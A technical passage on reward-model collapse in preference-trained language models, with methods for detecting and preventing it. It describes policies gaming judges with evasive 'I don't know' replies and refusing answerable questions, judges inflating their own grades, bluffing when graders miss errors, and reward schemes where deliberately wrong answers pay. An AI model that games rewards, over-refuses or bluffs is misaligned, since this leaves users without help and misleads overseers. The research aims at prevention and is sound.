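Sampling matters because *w* depends on the opponents. Suppose answer A has a Bradley-Terry score of 1, answer B has a score of 0, and a large group of poor answers each have a score of −5. Against the poor answers, A wins 99.8% of the time and B wins 99.3%, but against A and B themselves, their win rates differ by 23 percentage points. If 90% of the sampled answers are poor, the best policy with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.3, and if only 10% are poor, it multiplies them by 8. So as the policy improves and writes fewer poor answers, the same judge pushes it harder toward a single answer.

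Refreshing the reference model strengthens the push toward the top-ranked answer. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a fraction α determines how closely the reference follows the current policy, with α = 0 meaning a fixed reference. If the loop settles, it reaches the same policy as a loop with a fixed reference and a penalty of β(1 − α). With α = 0.9, the penalty is in effect a tenth as strong. With α = 1 and a consistent ranking of answers, which the Bradley-Terry model always gives, the top answer's share approaches 100%, as in the round-by-round takeover by "I don't know".

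If the preferences form a cycle, the loop may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + *a*, and a fraction λ of the sampled answers comes from the current policy. An even split between the three answers is unstable when

α² + *a*²λ² / (3β²) > 1

With win rates of 70%, α = 0.5 and fresh answers throughout, the left side is 0.58 when β = 0.2 and 1.58 when β = 0.1. Under the weaker penalty, the three answers keep taking turns as the most probable. The policy a developer ends up with therefore favours one answer depending on the round in which training stops, even though the judge has no overall favourite.

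To check this on realistic preferences, Chen and colleagues used human ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset, to build win-rate tables for groups of four answers. They compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as one of the dataset's rating scales, which itself helps create cycles. They then applied the formula for 3,000 rounds to 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Following the current policy more closely, or updating more strongly, increased oscillation in the tables with cycles and reduced variety in the others. They trained no language model, so the results show only how the formula behaves with plausible inputs.

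### Rewarding agreement

A loop can narrow a policy even faster if it rewards answers for agreeing with each other. For example, a policy might respond to requests for a novel recommendation with "It depends on your taste" 10% of the time, and otherwise pick evenly among 90 novels. If an answer's reward is the share of the policy's answers that match it, the stock reply gets 0.10 and each novel gets 0.01. With β = 0.1 and the reference refreshed each round, the stock reply's share rises to 21% after one round, 68% after two and 99.9% after three. Each novel gets a low reward because the policy divides its recommendations among many good ones. On a question with one right answer that the policy usually finds, the same reward would make the policy more accurate.

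A judge can drift in a similar way when it is trained on its own judgments. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the same model acted as the policy, the judge, and a "meta-judge", which compared two of the judge's gradings of the same answer and picked the more accurate one. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these choices and used DPO to train the judge toward the winning gradings.

The meta-judge picked the grading with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second, after one round of training. When both gradings gave the same grade, the share of cases in which it chose whichever came first rose from 48% to 88%. Two rounds of this training raised the judge's average grade for a fixed set of answers from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, and the researchers trained only the policy in the remaining two rounds. The judge could still separate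 some answers, partly because it had begun to give grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to use whole numbers.

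## How can the collapse be detected and prevented?

The score can rise even while a policy collapses into empty answers, so developers need tests that don't rely on it. They can run the first of these tests before training begins.

### Testing a stock answer before training

A developer can test the preference model on a few hundred questions that the policy usually answers correctly. The developer samples several answers to each question from the policy, and the preference model scores them along with a stock reply such as "I don't know". If the stock reply often gets the highest score, the policy can exploit the preference model by giving that reply.

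Kundu and colleagues used a stock refusal as a reference point, though for a different purpose. They used a preference model to score various policies' answers to 65 questions about power, survival and similar topics. They then converted the scores to Elo and set zero at the score of "I can't help you with that", so a policy with a positive rating did better on average than one that refused everything. Refusing some of those questions may be reasonable, so ordinary questions, where refusing is clearly worse, would be better for predicting a collapse.

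The score of "I don't know" should be compared with the scores of the policy's best answers, because counting how many answers it beats can be misleading. Suppose four sampled answers score −1, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and "I don't know" scores 0.5, which beats three of them. If the policy starts out saying "I don't know" 2% of the time, the formula for the best policy with β = 0.1 predicts that this share will fall to 0.4%, because training favours the answer that scores 0.8. If that answer scored 0.3 instead, the predicted share would be 30%. A small sample may miss good answers that are rare.

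The test also needs some unanswerable questions, such as what the user had for breakfast, where "I don't know" should win. A preference model that always ranked that answer last would pass the first part of the test and then train the policy to guess.

Showing the same pairs to the judge helps locate the fault. If the judge prefers the informative answers but the preference model doesn't, the training data probably contained too few pairs of this kind. If the judge prefers the empty answers too, the developer should look at the judge prompt first.

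### Counting abstentions during training

The overall rate of abstention is a weak indicator of whether a policy is collapsing. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 test questions into those the policy usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong. After training, two versions of the policy each answer "I don't know" to 400 of them.

| Questions | Number | "I don't know" before training | Version A | Version B |
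|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 600 | 12 | 40 | 240 |
| Usually wrong | 400 | 8 | 360 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

Version A abstains on 7% of the questions it could answer and 90% of those it couldn't. Version B abstains on 40% of both, so its abstentions don't depend on what it knows. If the answers they do give are right 90% of the time on questions they could answer and 10% of the time on the rest, A gives 508 right answers and 92 wrong ones, while B gives 348 right and 252 wrong.

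Researchers have used several methods to test whether a model can answer a question. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question and treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used the same 1,000 questions twice, first without an option to abstain and then with one. *I-CALM* (2026) prompts a model that says "I don't know" to add its best guess. If many of those guesses are right, the model is withholding answers it could have given.

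Some training methods generate the data needed to detect collapse as they run. Wei and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt. During training, abstention fell in groups that had at least one right answer and rose in groups that had only wrong answers and abstentions. A rise in both kinds of group would be an early sign of collapse.

Searching for the words "I don't know" will miss many evasive replies. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared a language model grader with a rule that flagged replies with an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one model, the grader classified 20% of replies as abstentions, while the rule flagged 1%.

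Developers also need a measure of helpfulness that doesn't depend on the judge, such as the crowdworker ratings that revealed the evasiveness in the good-for-humanity experiment.

### Putting a price on "I don't know"

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never costs anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and scoring answers as follows:

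- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer

By the earlier formula for when to abstain, answering then pays only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. (The preprint gives 2 for *t* = 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula and would put the threshold at two thirds.)

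*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies all three scores by 1 − *t*, so a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. This keeps the threshold the same but weakens the training signal. At *t* = 0.9, the signal is a tenth as strong as with the original scores.

A Bradley-Terry preference model can learn the same relative rewards from soft labels of the right strength, but hard labels can't express the differences in strength. The reward gap between "I don't know" and a wrong answer must be *t*/(1 − *t*) times the gap between a right answer and "I don't know". For *t* = 0.75, gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 would work. These correspond to soft labels of 82% for "I don't know" over a wrong answer, 62% for a right answer over "I don't know", and 88% for a right answer over a wrong one.

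Kalai and colleagues want test prompts to state the confidence threshold. A model that knows the threshold can adjust to it, but if the threshold is hidden, the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. Evaluators can also apply the rule without stating it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 80%. The products it tests were never given this rule, so the test measures how cautious they are by default.

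Small models respond poorly to a stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, using an equivalent scoring rule. At *t* = 0.75, all 12 scored lower than a model that always abstained would have. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

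A model with a stable estimate of its own accuracy wouldn't decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. The models did this on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one did it on 40%. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than a model that always abstains would.

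Moon also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold it hadn't trained on, the model answered 17% of questions, compared with 31% at the stricter threshold of 0.5. After two more thresholds were added to the training data, the model correctly answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at *t* = 0.75 took both versions of the model from answering almost nothing to answering about 93% of questions.

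### Three-valued rewards

Training can also use a fixed threshold that isn't stated in the prompt. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. They also tried other rewards for "I don't know" to see how much that value mattered.

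| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With a reward of 0, the trained model gave less than half as many wrong answers as before and more right ones. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the two-valued reward in the second row, but its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower.

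Wei and colleagues describe the last row as excessive abstention. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, replacing 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the additional withheld answers would therefore have been right. This is roughly what we would expect, because the scoring rule now discourages answers with a 50 to 75% chance of being right. Whether the model abstained too much depends on how bad a wrong answer is for the user.

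The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. "I don't know" therefore becomes more likely when a group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely when it contains more right ones. For example, a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know" has an average reward of −0.25, so "I don't know" scores above average. Wei and colleagues' statement that training penalizes abstention in any group with a right answer is therefore not quite correct.

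Supervised fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" can make a model give that reply to many questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original model answered 83% correctly. The fine-tuned model said "I don't know" to 91.3% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly. The model trained with three-valued rewards abstained on 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly.

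These results are consistent with the rapid collapse that Che and colleagues produced on questions where answering lost points on average, because Llama's right answers already outnumbered its wrong ones before training on CRAG with documents. A developer can check whether answering gains or loses points on average before training by scoring the starting policy on the training questions with the proposed penalty.

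### Early stopping and the KL penalty

The good-for-humanity policy performed best about halfway through its training on AI feedback, so stopping there would have avoided the worst of its evasiveness. Researchers call this decline with further training over-optimization, which is Goodhart's law applied to a preference model. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *SALMON* that the usual remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons of the current policy's answers. They report that Anthropic's early assistant needed weekly updates and that Meta collected comparisons weekly when it trained Llama 2.

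In newer work, Wei and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO with fresh comparisons in each round and tested the model on four benchmarks. The average share of wrong answers fell from 48.7% after the first round to 31.7% after the third, then rose to 42.8% after the fourth. In that last round, the share of "I don't know" fell from 24.0% to 16.4%, and the share of right answers also fell. Over-training can therefore make a model answer too readily, and a developer who watches only for empty replies would miss this.

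Early stopping works only if developers test the model often enough. Che and colleagues' model almost stopped answering within ten training steps, so developers testing every 50 steps would have detected the collapse only after it had happened.

A limit on total KL divergence is also an unreliable way to detect collapse. In the earlier example, complete collapse produces a divergence of only 3.9, so a model could collapse completely before reaching a stopping limit of 10. A larger β discourages collapse, but it also discourages useful changes.

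The KL penalty may not apply to abstention. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special token that lets a model give up partway through an answer. The reference model gives this token zero probability, which leaves the penalty undefined, so the method calculates it only over the other tokens. The penalty therefore doesn't keep the abstention rate near its starting value, and developers have to control the rate through the reward for abstaining.

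### Improving the judge

Sun, Shen and colleagues included the judge's principles in their preference model's input, so they could change what it rewarded during reinforcement learning without collecting new comparisons. They also trained the model on reversed principles, including one favouring answers that avoid addressing the task directly. This gives the model examples of evasion to recognise.

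The researchers noticed that their trained policies often gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised their own answers, or added unnecessary teaching examples to maths solutions. During training, they added a principle against each habit to the input, and they report that this was markedly effective. Adding principles takes much less work than collecting new comparisons, but someone has to read the outputs to notice the habits first.

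Another approach is to train the judge, but a judge trained only against its own standards can drift, as the inflated grades in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* showed.

Developers can compare two internal preference signals in a model trained with DPO, its verdict when it acts as a judge and the DPO score implied by its own probabilities. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of self-rewarding training on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In every round, the two signals disagreed on about half the pairs, as often as they would by chance.

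Their method trains the signals to agree and runs DPO only on pairs where they do. To make the judge's verdicts steadier, they averaged its probabilities over two prompt wordings and both answer orders. They report a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

Training only on pairs where the judge and the implied score agree offers little protection against a bias they share. Suppose the judge prefers the empty answer in 80% of mixed pairs and the implied score independently prefers it in 70%. They agree on the empty answer in 56% of these pairs and on the informative answer in 6%. The empty answer therefore wins in about 90% of the pairs kept for training, more often than under either signal alone.

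### Anchors outside the loop

Adding human comparisons of helpfulness is the best-supported remedy for evasiveness in a loop with an AI judge, but the comparisons that Kundu and colleagues added would cost about $100,000 or more, at a dollar or more each. A developer mainly worried about collapse could buy far fewer comparisons, each between an empty answer and an informative one. Using 2,000 such pairs instead of 198 would reduce the standard error in the earlier example from 0.16 to about 0.05, for perhaps a few thousand dollars.

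Judges from other model families are cheaper and can catch some errors that the policy misses. They are especially useful for checking whether a policy has only learned to score well with one grader. Wei and colleagues graded their CRAG results with three models from different families. The graders put the share of wrong answers at 42.9 to 45.3% before training and at 18.2%, 19.4% and 20.2% after.

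Where answers can be checked, checking them is the most reliable safeguard, but a bad checker can itself cause the collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model said "I don't know" to about 96% of questions, answered 3.6% incorrectly, and got almost none right.

They attribute this to rules that fail to recognise partly correct answers. Rejecting valid answers can sharply raise the threshold for answering. Suppose a checker accepts only 60% of right answers because the others use unexpected wording. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, answering then has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the model is right more than 83% of the time. If the checker accepts half or fewer, answering never has the higher expected reward, even when the model is certain. A developer can find this fault before training by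 running the checker on a few hundred answers that people have marked as correct.

### Does penalizing "I don't know" teach bluffing?

The main objection to these remedies is that a policy penalized for saying "I don't know" will make up answers instead. This happened when Wei and colleagues trained Llama with a two-valued reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer. On CRAG questions without retrieved documents, the share it declined fell from 15.4% to zero, while its share of right answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 12.7.

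The three-valued reward avoided this. On the same questions, it cut wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. On questions that invite guessing, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% and abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so right answers made up most of the difference.

So training can discourage unnecessary abstention without causing bluffing, provided wrong answers score lower than "I don't know" and the grader can recognise them. In the earlier example, bluffing scored higher than "I don't know" once the judge missed 60% or more of the errors. Wei and colleagues' success with graded factual questions therefore doesn't show that the same reward would work when a model judges its own answers without help.

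Wei and colleagues tried rewarding "I don't know" only on questions that the model couldn't answer, giving it 1 point on those the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The difference between right and wrong answers on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suggest that this sorting of questions became outdated as the model learned.

Another way to prevent the collapse is to remove abstention as a separate choice. In RLCR, a method Wei and colleagues describe, the model always answers and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and −*c*² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². This is never negative, so training doesn't favor an empty answer. A user or developer can later hide answers below any chosen confidence.

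The relative weights of accuracy and honest confidence in the reward matter. If the penalty for misstated confidence counted twice as much, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would have a negative average reward. The model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Che and colleagues, whose fix for collapse is similar to RLCR, also conclude that correctness must have the greater weight.

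A developer can also apply the threshold outside the policy and leave its weights unchanged, so the system can't damage the model's ability to answer. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and then judges in a fresh conversation whether its answer is correct. Software uses labelled questions to convert that judgment into a realistic probability and shows the answer only if the probability exceeds *t*. This system answered an average of 46% of questions at *t* = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9 across the 12 models.

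At *t* = 0.5, the system clearly beat the instruction to answer or say "I abstain". At 0.75, the difference was too small to be sure of. The system also depends on having enough labelled questions of the right kind. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about less familiar facts, it scored worse at 0.75 than always abstaining. On one model, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat that baseline at 0.75, but 200 were enough.
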